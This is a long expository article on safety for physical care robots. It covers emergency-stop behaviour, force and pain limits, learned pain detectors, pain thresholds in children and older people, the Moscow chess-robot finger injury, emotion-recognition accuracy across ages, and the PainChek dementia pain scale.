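If someone cries out when a care robot has lifted them halfway from a bed to a wheelchair, the safest reaction is usually to lower them slowly onto the nearest surface that can hold them. Freezing would leave them hanging in the grip that is hurting them, and going limp or pulling its arms away would let them fall. If they are just above the mattress, the robot should go back, and if they are just above the wheelchair, it should finish the lift. Designers have to plan the reaction for every stage of the movement, and they should require stronger evidence of pain before the robot abandons a lift than before it pauses a wash.

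The most drastic kind of emergency stop, called Stop Category 0, cuts a machine's power immediately. This makes an ordinary factory machine harmless, but it would make a walking humanoid fall over, as Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. At Siemens, they set up a Unitree G1 to carry small cubes between two workstations, with a light curtain across the open side of the work area. When someone breaks the beam, the robot stops but stays standing, with its motors still running. It also stands still if its wireless link to the safety controller fails.

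A humanoid robot stays upright only as long as its balancing software works, and nobody has certified that software for safety. Stopping in mid-step is especially hard because only one foot is on the ground. A humanoid lifting a patient would have to keep both itself and the patient from falling.

### Why learned detectors sit on top of fixed limits

Engineers rate a safety function, such as an emergency stop, by how rarely it fails dangerously, using five performance levels from a to e. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 robot standard requires level b for Class I robots, which are the weakest, and level d for Class II robots, which are all the others. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, or about 114 years of continuous running.

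No pain detector comes close to meeting level d. If a contact becomes painful once an hour and the detector misses one painful contact in ten, it will have 0.1 dangerous failures an hour, which is 100,000 times the maximum allowed.

Thumm and colleagues show how much work it takes to reach such a figure with machine learning. Their system predicts the region a person's body could occupy in the next moments, and the robot stops if its path would cross that region. To estimate the failure rate, they collected the system's wrong predictions and replayed them in simulation, with the person at 265 billion random positions around the robot. Four cases ended in a dangerous failure. They calculated that the rate was at most 0.95 per million hours, with 99.999% confidence, which is just within the limit for level d.

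This result holds only for conditions like those of the test, in which the movements came from one person who was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. It also isn't enough for certification, because the standard for safety functions requires protection against hardware and software faults, and the system has only a single channel with no backup.

Predictions of pain would be even harder to check. Thumm and colleagues could compare each prediction with the person's measured position, but for pain there are only self-reports. Researchers also could not ethically hurt people often enough to count such rare failures.

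Designers therefore usually leave safety to fixed force limits and add the learned behaviour on top. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes using AI inside a safety function from using a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls. The care robots in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) take the second approach, adapting their behaviour to their surroundings but making an emergency stop if the force passes a preset limit. Ding and colleagues likewise gave their humanoid a laser-scanning obstacle detector, but left it out of their safety calculations because nobody had established its reliability.

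With this arrangement, a person whose pain the detector misses is no worse off than with a robot that has no detector, as long as the designers don't raise the force limits because they trust the detector. False alarms can still do harm, for instance by interrupting a lift, so it is safest if the detector can trigger only reactions that the designers have already judged safe at that stage of the task.

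European law gives manufacturers another reason to keep learned detectors out of safety functions. The EU's new Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*. The wording leaves it unclear whether this covers a detector that stops learning before it goes on sale. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains that after a change to EU law in 2026, machine builders should not also need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

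### PrioriTouch, a robot that adapts to complaints

A robot that stays below fixed limits can still adjust to the person it is touching. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where this is difficult. A robot that reaches across someone in bed to wipe their far arm may also rest against their chest and shoulder, and if it eases off in one place, it may press harder in another.

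The robot starts with a comfort threshold for each part of the body:

comfort threshold = 0.7 × pain limit × acceptance of touch

The pain limits are the Magdeburg ones. The acceptance figures come from a survey in which 98 adults aged 32 to 77, about half of whom reported a disability, marked on a drawing where they would let a home-helper robot touch them. A body part's acceptance is the number of times people chose it divided by the number for the most popular part. If people chose the abdomen half as often as the most popular part, its threshold would be 0.7 × 60 × 0.5 = 21 N.

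The formula treats reluctance to be touched as sensitivity to pain. People rarely chose the buttocks, probably for privacy, so the robot would press very lightly there, although they can bear considerable force. For the most popular body parts, the threshold may be too high. Based on the spread of pain thresholds that the Magdeburg team measured on the thigh, nearly half of people would report pain by 70% of the limit. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) uses 35% of the same limits for every body part, and by the same estimate only about 7% of people would report pain by that level.

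If the person says "my stomach hurts a bit", the software interprets this as a request for slightly less force on the abdomen and lowers the threshold there. It also learns which contacts matter most when it can't satisfy them all. It ranks its aims, such as keeping the force on the abdomen low or following the wiping path, and lower-ranked aims can use only the freedom of movement that higher-ranked ones leave. A ranking scores well if it gives the right priority to the body part the person mentioned, and loses points for every newton above a threshold.

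After a complaint, the arm backs away to a safe position, because trying out rankings on a real person could hurt them. The software tests rankings on a simulated copy of the robot and the person before the arm resumes work. These pauses averaged 52 seconds and shortened to about 30 as the software's estimates improved. That is bearable during a wash but would be far too long in the middle of a lift.

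In simulated bed baths, the robot exceeded the comfort thresholds less often than a robot with a fixed ranking or one that gave priority to the largest excess. The simulated patients complained whenever the force passed a threshold the researchers assigned to them. This shows that the learning works, but not that the thresholds match what real people find comfortable.

The team also ran two studies in which the robot touched people. In one, 11 people aged 21 to 28 without mobility limitations sat in a wheelchair or lay on a bed while the robot rested its arm on their arm or abdomen. They gave feedback either in words or as a change in force, in newtons, and a researcher behind the scenes stood in for the software. Ten of the 11 preferred words, which they found less mentally demanding and less irritating. The study compared only the two ways of giving feedback and didn't test how well the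 robot adapted.

In the other study, the robot wiped ground coffee off the arms and legs of eight people who kept still and pretended to have limited mobility. Seven preferred PrioriTouch to the simpler version, which gave priority to the largest excess. On a five-point scale, they rated PrioriTouch 3.06 for cleaning, against 2.53 for the simpler version, 4.82 against 4.65 for comfort, and 4.65 against 4.59 for safety. The differences in comfort and safety are tiny, partly because the simpler version already scored close to the maximum.

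The researchers acknowledge that the software learns more slowly from vague complaints, and that a person currently has to steer the arm by remote control to create the path it follows. They plan to work with people who have limited mobility, some of whom may be unable to speak up when a contact hurts. If a patient doesn't complain, the software can't correct its comfort thresholds and keeps using the ones derived from the survey.

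## Do the limits and detectors work for children and older people?

Most of the limits for cobots come from pain tests on healthy adults, and so do the comfort thresholds that PrioriTouch keeps using when a patient stays silent. The volunteers in Mainz were 18 to 66 years old. Researchers know much less about the loads that hurt or injure children and people over 70, and programs that analyze faces tend to make more mistakes with both groups.

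### Lighter bodies and growing bones

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, used a dummy that represents a child of three to five, 1 metre tall and weighing 15 kg, with a 2.7 kg head. For an adult's face, ISO/TS 15066 assumes an effective mass of 4.4 kg. The standard's speed formula is based on force, and a lighter head gives way more easily, so the formula would let the 12 kg robot hit the child's head at 0.16 metres per second, compared with 0.13 for an adult's. But at equal speed, the model predicts 17% less force on the child's face and 35% more acceleration of the head, which is what strains the neck and brain.

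A child's hands and limbs are also narrower, so the same push is spread over less skin. If a gripper touches half as much skin on a child's finger as on an adult's, the same force produces twice the pressure.

A person's height also affects where a robot hits them. A cobot arm kept below an adult's head height may be level with a child's face. In the crash tests, a mobile robot that hit the adult dummy on the shin hit the child dummy on the chest or head.

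Children's bones bend more than adults' and contain growth plates, bands of cartilage near the ends that are weaker than the bone around them. Damage to a growth plate can affect how the bone grows. Because a child's ribs are flexible, a blow may also injure the organs behind them without breaking the ribs. Paez-Granados and Billard note that researchers lack the data to estimate such internal injuries from how far a chest is compressed.

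In the tests, a wheeled mobility device hit the dummies at 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 metres per second. It weighed 60 kg by itself, like many delivery robots, and 133 kg with an adult dummy on board. At the top speed, roughly the combined speed of a robot and a person walking towards it, the child had a 14% chance of a serious head injury. The chance of a serious chest injury was 32% with the device alone and 51% with the adult dummy on board. At the two lower speeds, there was no significant risk to the child's head or chest.

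Paez-Granados and Billard also ran a computer model, which predicted that a robot moving at 0.15 metres per second would concuss a child under 18 kg if it hit the child's head. That is hard to believe, since toddlers bump into furniture faster than that every day. The crash tests don't rule out a concussion, because the dummies could not register internal head injuries, but the tests deserve more weight than the model.

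Falls were dangerous at every speed. When the child dummy hit the concrete floor, a serious head injury was more likely than not in 7 of 14 trials. Pain limits don't cover injuries from falls because they apply to the load where the robot touches the person.

### When does pressure start to hurt a child?

Medical researchers have measured pain thresholds in children, but not with robots in mind. Findings differ on how these thresholds change with age. *Mechanical pain sensitivity of deep tissues in children* reports that thresholds on a forearm muscle rose until about age 9 and dipped slightly after 10. *The Influence of Site of Stimulation, Age, and Gender on Pain Threshold*, a study of 69 healthy children aged 6 to 17, notes that earlier reports conflicted on whether thresholds rise with age.

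*Pain hypersensitivity in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* gives the most useful figures for a robot designer because they are forces, measured at the base of the thumb. Half of the 151 healthy European children had reported pain by 45.8 N. Among 58 children with arthritis, half had reported it by 10.3 N, although none had visible inflammation at that spot.

The ISO/TS 15066 force limit for a trapped hand is 140 N, about three times the first figure and nearly 14 times the second. The comparison is rough because the force limit is meant for blunt surfaces and these tests used a small tip. But if the tip had the usual area of 1 cm², the pressure limits for the hand, which start at 190 N/cm², are even further above what the children reported. A robot that exercises the hands of children with arthritis would need its own limits.

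Such data are scarce partly because the test is hard for a child, who has to understand the difference between pressure and pain, concentrate, and respond at the right moment. *Current Evidence for Biological Biomarkers and Mechanisms Underlying Acute to Chronic Pain* cites a study of 176 children that found this kind of sensory testing feasible only above the age of five. Van den Bosch, van Dijk and colleagues (2017), in *Thermal quantitative sensory testing in healthy Dutch children and adolescents*, tested heat and cold pain from age 8 and still had to exclude 2 of 71 children because their attention lapsed.

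A distracted child also appears less sensitive than they are, because the force keeps rising until they respond. At 5 N per second, a one-second lapse in attention adds 5 N to the measured threshold, which is about half the typical threshold of the children with arthritis.

Ethics is the other obstacle. Pressing slowly on a child's thumb until they say it hurts is an accepted medical test, but an ethics committee seems unlikely to approve the Magdeburg pendulum for six-year-olds, or a test of how much pain they can bear. Children's limits for bumps will probably have to come from dummies, computer models and accident records, none of which directly measures pain.

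### Does pain start later in old age?

If older people felt pain at lower pressures, adult limits would be too high for them. If they felt it at higher pressures, the limits might seem safe. The evidence is mixed. *Personal influencing factors for pressure* (2022) pooled 54 studies of healthy people and found weak evidence that age affects the pressure at which people feel pain, and only for the shoulder and arm. It rated 40 of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

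Where individual studies find a difference, older people usually need more pressure before they feel pain. Park and colleagues found higher pain thresholds in men over 30 than in men under 30 at all 15 points they tested. The gap was about 30% at the base of the neck and under 3% on the forehead, the finger pad and the back of the hand. The men over 30 had an average age of only 38.5, so the study is weak evidence about old age.

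Waller, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values*, tested 212 pain-free adults aged 41 to 70. Young adults were more sensitive at the neck, and young women at the lower back, but age made no clear difference at the leg or wrist. *Reference Values of Joint-Specific Pressure Pain Thresholds in Healthy Male Individuals* reports tests on 407 men, which found an effect of age only at the elbow, where men over 50 had thresholds about 18% higher than men under 30. *Reference intervals and sources of variation of pressure pain threshold* also concludes, from 158 people in Japan, that the effect of age depends on where the tester presses.

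In contrast, *Building a Biopsychosocial Conceptual Framework to Explore Pressure Ulcer Pain* cites studies in which older people had lower pressure pain thresholds. The findings probably differ partly because the studies recruited different kinds of people. Researchers who want reference values recruit people without pain, which excludes many older people. *Pain thresholds in elderly individuals* covers 230 people aged 60 to 96 at two research centres, 48% of whom had chronic pain. Their average threshold was about 45 N, against 55 N for the others. Sex made a bigger difference than chronic pain in this study, with women averaging 44 N and men 63 N. The chronic pain group had a higher proportion of women, which explains part of its lower average.

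A higher threshold doesn't necessarily mean less pain. In *Age-Related Changes in Pain Perception Are Associated With Altered Functional Connectivity*, older participants had higher thresholds than younger ones at the finger, wrist and shoulder, yet they rated the pain as more intense. This may be partly because it took more pressure to reach their thresholds. Still, a robot that waits for a reaction is a poor safeguard for someone who notices pain late and then feels it strongly.

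### Fragile skin and bone

Older people may be injured by a smaller load than everyone else, even if they feel pain at the same load. Skin thins with age and its layers hold together less firmly, so a sleeve or gripper that drags along an arm can tear it. Blood-thinning drugs make bruises more likely, and osteoporosis weakens bones. Paez-Granados and Billard put the risk of fracture over the age of 70 at 1.68 times the usual figure for men and 1.89 times for women. For their adult dummy, the risk of a broken shin was 7.7% at 1 metre per second, which is slower than walking pace. If the ratio for women applies directly, the risk for a woman over 70 would be almost 15% at that speed.

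The assumption that pain comes before injury is less safe for older people. The Magdeburg researchers' factor of three between the start of pain and the start of bruising describes healthy adults. Suppose an older man's pain threshold at the elbow is 18% higher than a young man's, and his skin bruises at half the force. The margin shrinks from 3 to about 1.3, so a robot could bruise him soon after he first feels pain. The halving is hypothetical, because nobody seems to have measured the force at which bruising begins in people over 70.

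Long contact can also cause pressure ulcers, which form when body weight or a device presses on the same skin for hours, at loads well below any collision limit. A care robot that supports someone's heel or back for a long time would need a limit on duration as well as on force.

These findings are a reason to base limits on injury as well as pain for robots that handle frail people. Until someone collects the data, a designer can only use lower forces, softer surfaces and shorter contact than the cobot limits require.

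### The chess robot in Moscow

In the best-known case of a robot hurting a child, a robot arm gripped a seven-year-old opponent's finger at the Moscow Open chess tournament on 19 July 2022. Assembly's *How to conduct a robot risk assessment* describes the machine as a six-axis tabletop arm with a two-finger gripper that was playing three opponents at once. According to McGourty's *Chess robot breaks boy's finger*, the robot had taken a piece off a square but had not yet put its own piece there when the boy reached in to recapture.

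*Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (AP, 2022) describes the video, in which four adults rush in and struggle to free the boy. This took them about 15 seconds, according to The Washington Times (2022). The boy finished the tournament with his finger in a cast. *Robot squeezes finger* (ChessTech, 2022) disputes the fracture, but Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, confirmed it to the news agency TASS.

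Officials mostly talked about the boy's timing. *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (The Irish Times, 2022) quotes Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, as saying that the child had apparently violated "certain safety rules" and that the robot was "absolutely safe". Lazarev was more critical of the machine. *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022) quotes him as saying that the operators had apparently "overlooked some flaws".

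No official technical account seems to have followed, so what the robot sensed is partly guesswork. It must have been able to follow the game, but that required only knowing which squares were occupied. O'Sullivan (2022), in *A robot breaks a seven-year-old's finger*, mentions the possible explanation that the robot mistook the finger for a chess piece. The law professor Ryan Calo made a similar point to Michigan Public (2022), adding that the robot should have been able to tell the two apart. Whatever sensors it had, the robot did not let go when the boy tried to pull free or when the adults pulled at his hand.

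There had been a warning in 2010, when, McGourty writes, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik offered the robot his hand for a draw while it was paused and had to snatch it back when the arm played on. The Moscow Times' *Russian chess playing robot breaks child prodigy's finger* (2022) reports that the accident was said to be the first in the robot's 15 years. That is a good record for the number of games played, but it is little evidence of what happens once a hand is in the way.

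This robot needed a limit on its grip force more than it needed a pain detector. A chess piece weighs perhaps 50 grams, or half a newton. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, each gripper finger has to press with only about 0.5 N to hold it, so 5 N would leave a tenfold margin. Most of the children with arthritis reported pain only at forces above 5 N. A gripper limited to that force could have closed on the boy's finger without hurting him much, even if the software mistook the finger for a chess piece. A sensor that stopped the arm whenever a hand was over the board would have been a sensible addition, but the organisers relied on the seven-year-old to remember to wait his turn.

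### Children's faces

A robot that can't rely on adult force limits might depend more on reading a child's face, but the programs that read expressions have mostly learned from adults. In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) tested five freely available programs that sort faces into emotions such as happiness, fear and anger. They used four collections of photographs and two of video, all showing children. All five programs had been trained on AffectNet, a large set of internet photographs, mainly of adults.

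| Test | Accuracy of the five programs |
|---|---|
| Posed studio portraits of children (80 images) | 66–96% |
| Varied portraits of children aged 2 to 8 (1,192 images) | 49–64% |
| Spontaneous video, six emotions | 30–42% |

On the video, a program that always answered "happy" would have been right 34% of the time. The task was difficult partly because the children moved and talked, and speech changes the shape of a face more than most emotions do. A child whom a robot is helping to dress or exercise would also move and talk.

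The age of the faces doesn't fully explain the low scores. The same programs scored only 44% to 68% on AffectNet's test photographs, and untrained adults who rated the varied portraits averaged 66%. Those portraits are therefore hard for people as well as programs, and the best programs came close to the human raters. Hallmen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't isolate the effect of age.

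The programs were 69% accurate on faces with a closed mouth and 46% accurate on faces with an open one, and 65% of the errors on open mouths were "surprise". The more the jaw dropped, the more often the programs labeled the face as surprised. They labeled 56% of frightened faces as surprised and only 38% correctly. This is a serious weakness for a robot that touches children, because children open their mouths wide when they scream or cry, and few designers would make a robot stop when it detects surprise.

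Accuracy was also lower for South Asian children, at 53% compared with about 60% for Black and white children, though the set included only ten South Asian children. Accuracy was about 6 points lower for faces turned away from the camera.

### Older faces

*Faces or Models?* (Wang, November 2026) is a better-controlled test of age. It used photographs of 171 adults posing six expressions in the same studio, with the same lighting and background. Five programs were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31. Human raters were also less accurate on the older faces, but by only 8.6 points.

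The programs made different errors depending on the photographs they were trained on. The two trained on AffectNet, a collection of internet photographs, recognised 90% to 95% of young neutral faces but 30% to 33% of older ones. They classified 62% of the older neutral faces as sad or angry. The three trained on RAF-DB, another internet collection, did better on neutral faces, but their recognition rates were lower for older faces than for young ones by 37 percentage points on fear, 31 on disgust and 19 on anger. In a care robot, the first kind of program would raise false alarms and the second would miss distress.

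An alarm that sounds for 62% of calm older people would be nearly useless. Even if it also caught every distressed older person, each alarm would raise the estimated odds of distress by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 8 in the previous section's example. For young faces, the same calculation gives a factor of more than 10.

The RAF-DB programs also gave less trustworthy confidence scores for older faces, so a robot couldn't use those scores to decide when to ignore the camera. Their accuracy depended on how tightly the software cropped the picture. A slightly looser crop lowered it by 26 to 44 points on young faces, more than age did. Wang could set the crop for every photograph, but a robot's camera moves, which would make the crop harder to control.

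### Retraining the last layer

These programs work in two stages. Most of the neural network turns a picture into a list of numbers that describe the face. A small final layer weighs these numbers and picks an expression. Hallmen's team and Wang both left the first stage unchanged and trained a new final layer on faces from the group the programs had done poorly on.

Training a new layer on 108 children raised the five programs' scores on varied portraits of 46 other children from 48–66% to 75–91%. Photographs of 10 to 25 children were enough for most of the gain. In a version that mixed adults and children, accuracy on adults fell by at most 1.5 points, and one program's accuracy on open-mouthed children rose from 49% to 85%. Wang found that a final layer trained on young faces left a gap of 11 to 21 points between young and older people, while one trained on older faces left a gap of 4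 points or less.

So the networks already extract the relevant details from young and old faces, and the errors come from how the last layer uses them. This helps robot makers, because retraining that layer takes little computation and data from only a few people.

But some of the improvement comes from adapting to a particular set of photographs. In Wang's study, one program as released recognised 78% of the older people's expressions. It recognised 88% with a final layer trained only on young people from the same studio, and 94% with one trained on older people. More than half of the gain therefore came without training on older faces, although dropping "surprise" from the possible answers may account for a little of it. Hallmen and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to new pictures by training programs on three collections of images of children and testing them on the fourth.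 Two programs improved by 4 or 5 points, one hardly changed, and two got worse. A maker would therefore need pictures from the place where the robot will work, taken with its own camera.

Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, changed the whole training process instead. They estimated the ages of the people in AffectNet by computer and weighted errors on under-represented age groups more heavily. Recognition of older people's expressions improved, especially for neutral, sad and angry faces. Their only test photographs of older people came from the same studio collection that Wang used, so it's unclear how far this carries over to a care home.

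The more basic limit is that all these programs classify emotions and have no category for pain, so they have to label a child with a pinched finger as afraid, angry, sad or surprised. Most of the pictures are also posed. To retrain the final layer for pain, a maker would need pictures of the faces of children or frail older people in real pain, with reliable labels for how much pain they felt.

### Invented faces in pain

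*SynPain* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) addresses this shortage with 5,355 pairs of computer-generated pictures of people who don't exist, aged 20 to 35 or 75 to 93. Each pair shows a neutral face and the same face in pain or doing something else, such as talking or laughing.

The team then tested an existing pain detector that compares each face with the person's own neutral face. It was trained on the shoulder patients and on videos of 95 older adults, about half of them with severe dementia. Given one picture with pain and one without, it scored the painful one higher 73% of the time for young faces and 66% of the time for old ones (chance would be 50%). Two other accuracy measures showed no disadvantage for older faces, probably because more of the older pictures showed pain. The detector was also worse with men (67%) than with women (75%).

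FaceReader, a commercial program that measures facial action units, found no face at all in 6.8% of the pictures of older people and 1.2% of those of young people. It failed on 12.4% of the faces in pain, against 1.2% of the neutral ones, and on 30% of Black faces in pain. A robot that treats "no face found" as "no sign of pain" would therefore miss some people who are in pain.

The results depend on whether the generator draws pain realistically. Two people who checked the pictures agreed with the intended expression at least 94% of the time, so the faces look like pain to an observer. But they may show what people expect pain to look like at 80, and real faces may show it more faintly. A detector trained only on the older pictures also did worse on older faces (64%) than one trained only on young pictures (70%), which is unexpected and a reason for caution. However, adding the older synthetic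 faces to the training material improved detection of pain in real older adults by 2.4 percentage points on a measure called average precision, which is some evidence that the pictures are realistic.

### Infant cries

Babies can't pose, rate their pain or follow instructions, so researchers usually label recordings of their cries by what was happening at the time. A cry during a heel prick for a blood test counts as pain, and a cry before a feed counts as hunger. But a program trained on these recordings can also learn the sounds of the clinic, such as a nurse's voice or a monitor. Taati and colleagues note that developers often train pain detectors for people who can't report pain, including infants, on private recordings, so other teams can't easily check the results.

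Pain cries tend to start abruptly, with a long first wail and a pause for breath, while hunger cries usually build up. But a hungry baby left waiting can sound much like one in pain. Naouali and El Othmani's accuracy figures combine newborns and adults, so they don't show how well the program worked for newborns.

A robot that holds or moves a baby could manage without knowing whether the baby is crying from pain, fear or hunger. If the baby starts to cry during contact, the robot should ease off and call an adult. Distress is harder to detect in a baby who is too ill or too premature to cry loudly, because the microphone picks up almost nothing.

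## What happens when a person cannot say that it hurts?

Many adults can't report pain in words either. *The story of pain in people with dementia* (Patrascu, Berge and colleagues, 2025) describes Victor, a 79-year-old in a Norwegian nursing home. A stroke left him with dementia, paralysis on his right side, nerve pain in his right shoulder and aphasia, a loss of language. When the shoulder hurts, he becomes agitated and makes frightened sounds.

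Suppose a robot helps Victor into a shirt. Asking him whether it hurts won't work, and he can't press a stop button with his right hand. Nerve pain can flare up at a light touch, so a low force reading doesn't rule out pain. The remaining signs are his agitation and frightened sounds, but he might also react this way without pain, because a machine is tugging at his sleeve.

### How different conditions hide pain

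A person with dementia may no longer understand the question "does it hurt?", or may have forgotten the pain by the time somebody asks, but their face usually still reacts. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* cites a study in which patients with dementia reacted to pain more strongly than people without it. *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* also notes that non-verbal reactions persist in moderate dementia but can be exaggerated. A camera may therefore still pick up clear reactions, but a strong grimace doesn't necessarily mean strong pain.

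Someone with aphasia but no dementia may know what hurts but be unable to say so. Many can still nod, point at a picture or squeeze a switch. Some mix up "yes" and "no", so a robot that asks whether to continue may get the wrong answer. A stroke often weakens one side of the face as well, and Taati and colleagues warn that the pictures used to train pain detectors don't include the lopsided expressions this causes.

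Cerebral palsy affects muscle control, so involuntary grimaces and stiffening can cause false alarms from a camera or muscle sensor. If the person can't pull an arm away, the robot has no such movement to detect. People with intellectual disability may show pain in ways a stranger would misread, such as laughing, going quiet or hitting themselves.

Some autistic people speak little, and some show pain faintly or late, which a carer can mistake for feeling less pain. Others find a light touch overwhelming, so a robot could cause them severe distress at a force far below any pain limit.

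Sedation reduces speech, movement and facial expression all at once, and muscle-relaxing drugs stop movement altogether without relieving pain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the PMD-200 monitor described earlier as an aid to clinical judgment for adults under general anaesthesia. That authorisation does not cover lightly sedated patients being turned in bed by a robot.

People with paralysis or nerve damage may feel no pain for a robot to detect. If a spinal injury has cut off feeling in someone's legs, even a perfect pain detector would find nothing while a strap wore through the skin. The leg bones also weaken after such an injury, so a robot that bends a stiff knee could break one without the person noticing. The body may still react, but usually only after the harm has begun. If the spinal injury is in the upper back or neck, damage below it can cause a sudden,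 dangerous rise in blood pressure, with a pounding headache and sweating.

### Scales that a carer fills in

Nurses have worked on this problem for decades. They mainly use observational pain scales, in which a carer watches the person and scores signs such as facial expression, sounds and movement.

*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) describes two common scales for assessing pain in people who cannot report it. Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD) has five items: breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be consoled. The carer gives each 0 to 2 points, and a total of 2 or more counts as pain. A woman who moans occasionally, frowns and fidgets while a nurse moves her to a chair, but breathes normally and needs no consoling, scores 3. The Abbey Pain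 Scale has six items worth up to 3 points each and sorts the total into no, mild, moderate or severe pain.

A frown and a tense posture are enough to reach the PAINAD cut-off, and a frightened person shows both. Sampson and colleagues point out that such scales are based on the assumption that pain causes any discomfort they detect. A carer also observes the person for only a few minutes of the day. The scales work best just after the person has moved, because movement brings out pain that does not show at rest. This is encouraging for robotics, since a robot that dresses or turns someone is moving them.

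### What PainChek automates

PainChek is a phone and tablet app that combines such a scale with face analysis. The user points the camera at the person for three seconds, and software checks for nine facial movements linked to pain. The user then uses checklists to mark each remaining sign as present or absent. Each sign that is present adds one point.

| Domain | Yes-or-no indicators | Who records them |
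|---|---|---|
| Face | 9 | software |
| Voice | 9 | carer |
| Movement | 7 | carer |
| Behaviour | 7 | carer |
| Activity | 4 | carer |
| Body | 6 | carer |

A total score of 0 to 6 out of 42 means no pain, 7 to 11 means mild pain, 12 to 15 means moderate pain, and 16 or more means severe pain.

The software therefore decides at most 9 of the 42 points. If the carer ticked nothing else, a man who showed all nine facial signs would be rated "mild pain", and one who showed six would be rated "no pain". The company's scale makes sense as a whole, but a robot maker couldn't use the camera part alone with the same cut-offs.

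The FDA (2025) authorised PainChek in October 2025 for non-verbal people with moderate to severe dementia in nursing homes. Staff must interpret the result alongside all other clinical information. The authorisation does not cover people with aphasia alone, cerebral palsy or a learning disability.

### How well PainChek agrees with other scales

*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) reports the US validation, in 103 nursing home residents with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. Two raters assessed each resident at rest and after movement, one with PainChek and the other with the Abbey scale, and neither knew the other's result.

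| Pain level | Agreement between the two scales | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 75.5% |
| Mild | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| Moderate | 75.0% | 82.8% |
| Severe | 83.3% | 38.3% |

If predictive value has its usual meaning, the share of a tool's results that the reference confirms, then about a quarter of PainChek's "no pain" results went to residents whom the Abbey rater judged to be in pain. That would be the most important number in the table for a robot, because it would carry on after a "no pain" result. The figure for severe pain is probably low because there were few severe cases. PainChek gave more consistent results than the Abbey scale when raters repeated the test (0.73 against 0.59, where 1 is perfect).

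The agreement between PainChek and the Abbey scale is less impressive than it looks, because PainChek's developers set its cut-offs by comparison with that scale (*Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*). Kreshnik Hoti and Jeff Hughes, two of the US study's five authors, list PainChek as their affiliation.

Sampson and colleagues, who list only university and hospital affiliations, tested the app on 63 patients with dementia in two London hospitals. Two researchers scored the same patient at the same time. At rest, they chose the same pain level 78% of the time. But 86% of all the ratings were "no pain", so two people rating at random in those proportions would have agreed about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.15 at rest and 0.42 after movement. Sampson and colleagues warn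 that kappa can mislead when nearly every rating is the same, and an alternative measure gave 0.76 at rest.

The scales also differed in how many patients they identified as being in pain. At rest, PainChek recorded pain in 14% of its assessments. PAINAD found it in 40% of the patients and the Abbey scale in 43%. Patients who scored high on one scale tended to score high on the others, so the scales differ mostly in their cutoffs for pain. Nobody can tell which cutoff is right, because these patients couldn't reliably report their own pain.

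The checklist has another weakness in hospitals. Six of its items, such as altered sleep or changed routines, require knowing the person for a week. When the researchers dropped them, exact agreement at rest rose from 78% to 87%. Part of that gain may be arithmetic, since having fewer items lowers the totals and puts more people in the "no pain" group.

### Two million assessments

Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026), in *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor*, analysed 2,125,022 PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, made between February 2018 and June 2023. Just over half of the residents scored above the "no pain" range at least once. Those who seemed distressed had 12 times the odds of moderate or severe pain, and those with altered sleep had 6 times the odds, while wandering made no difference.

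The database's main flaw, which its size can't make up for, is that "distressed" is itself one of the 42 indicators, so ticking it raises the pain score that it then appears to predict. The paper acknowledges this and says that the results show which signs occur together. The study also had no information on other illnesses or on drugs. A urinary infection, for instance, can cause confusion, which the app would count towards pain.

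PainChek has ties to this research too. It supplied the data, and *What digital decoding can tell us* (Hughes, Chivers and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract by the same four people, lists the company as an affiliation for both Hughes and Hoti. The other two, Paola Chivers and Ipsit Vahia, have no listed connection to it. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but the independent London study is the better guide to accuracy, even though it is far smaller.

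### What a bedside scale can tell a robot

A scale can help before and after a robot session. A carer could score Victor while gently moving his arm by hand, and cancel the robot session if his shoulder was sore that day. A score afterwards could show that the session had left him worse off.

Pain scales are too slow to use during contact. In the three seconds of a face scan, an arm pulling a sleeve at 5 centimetres per second travels 15 centimetres. The checklists take longer, with estimates for a whole assessment ranging from one minute to three. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* (Félix, Fernandes and colleagues, including Hughes and Hoti, 2026) reports a usability test in which 19 newly trained carers typically needed about five and a half minutes, though describing their thoughts aloud slowed them down. Care work involves many interruptions, but only 42% of the carers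 managed to interrupt an assessment and save it correctly.

A score of 13 also doesn't show when the pain began or which contact caused it, and a robot needs to know both to react. The score could come from a bad hip that the robot never touched.

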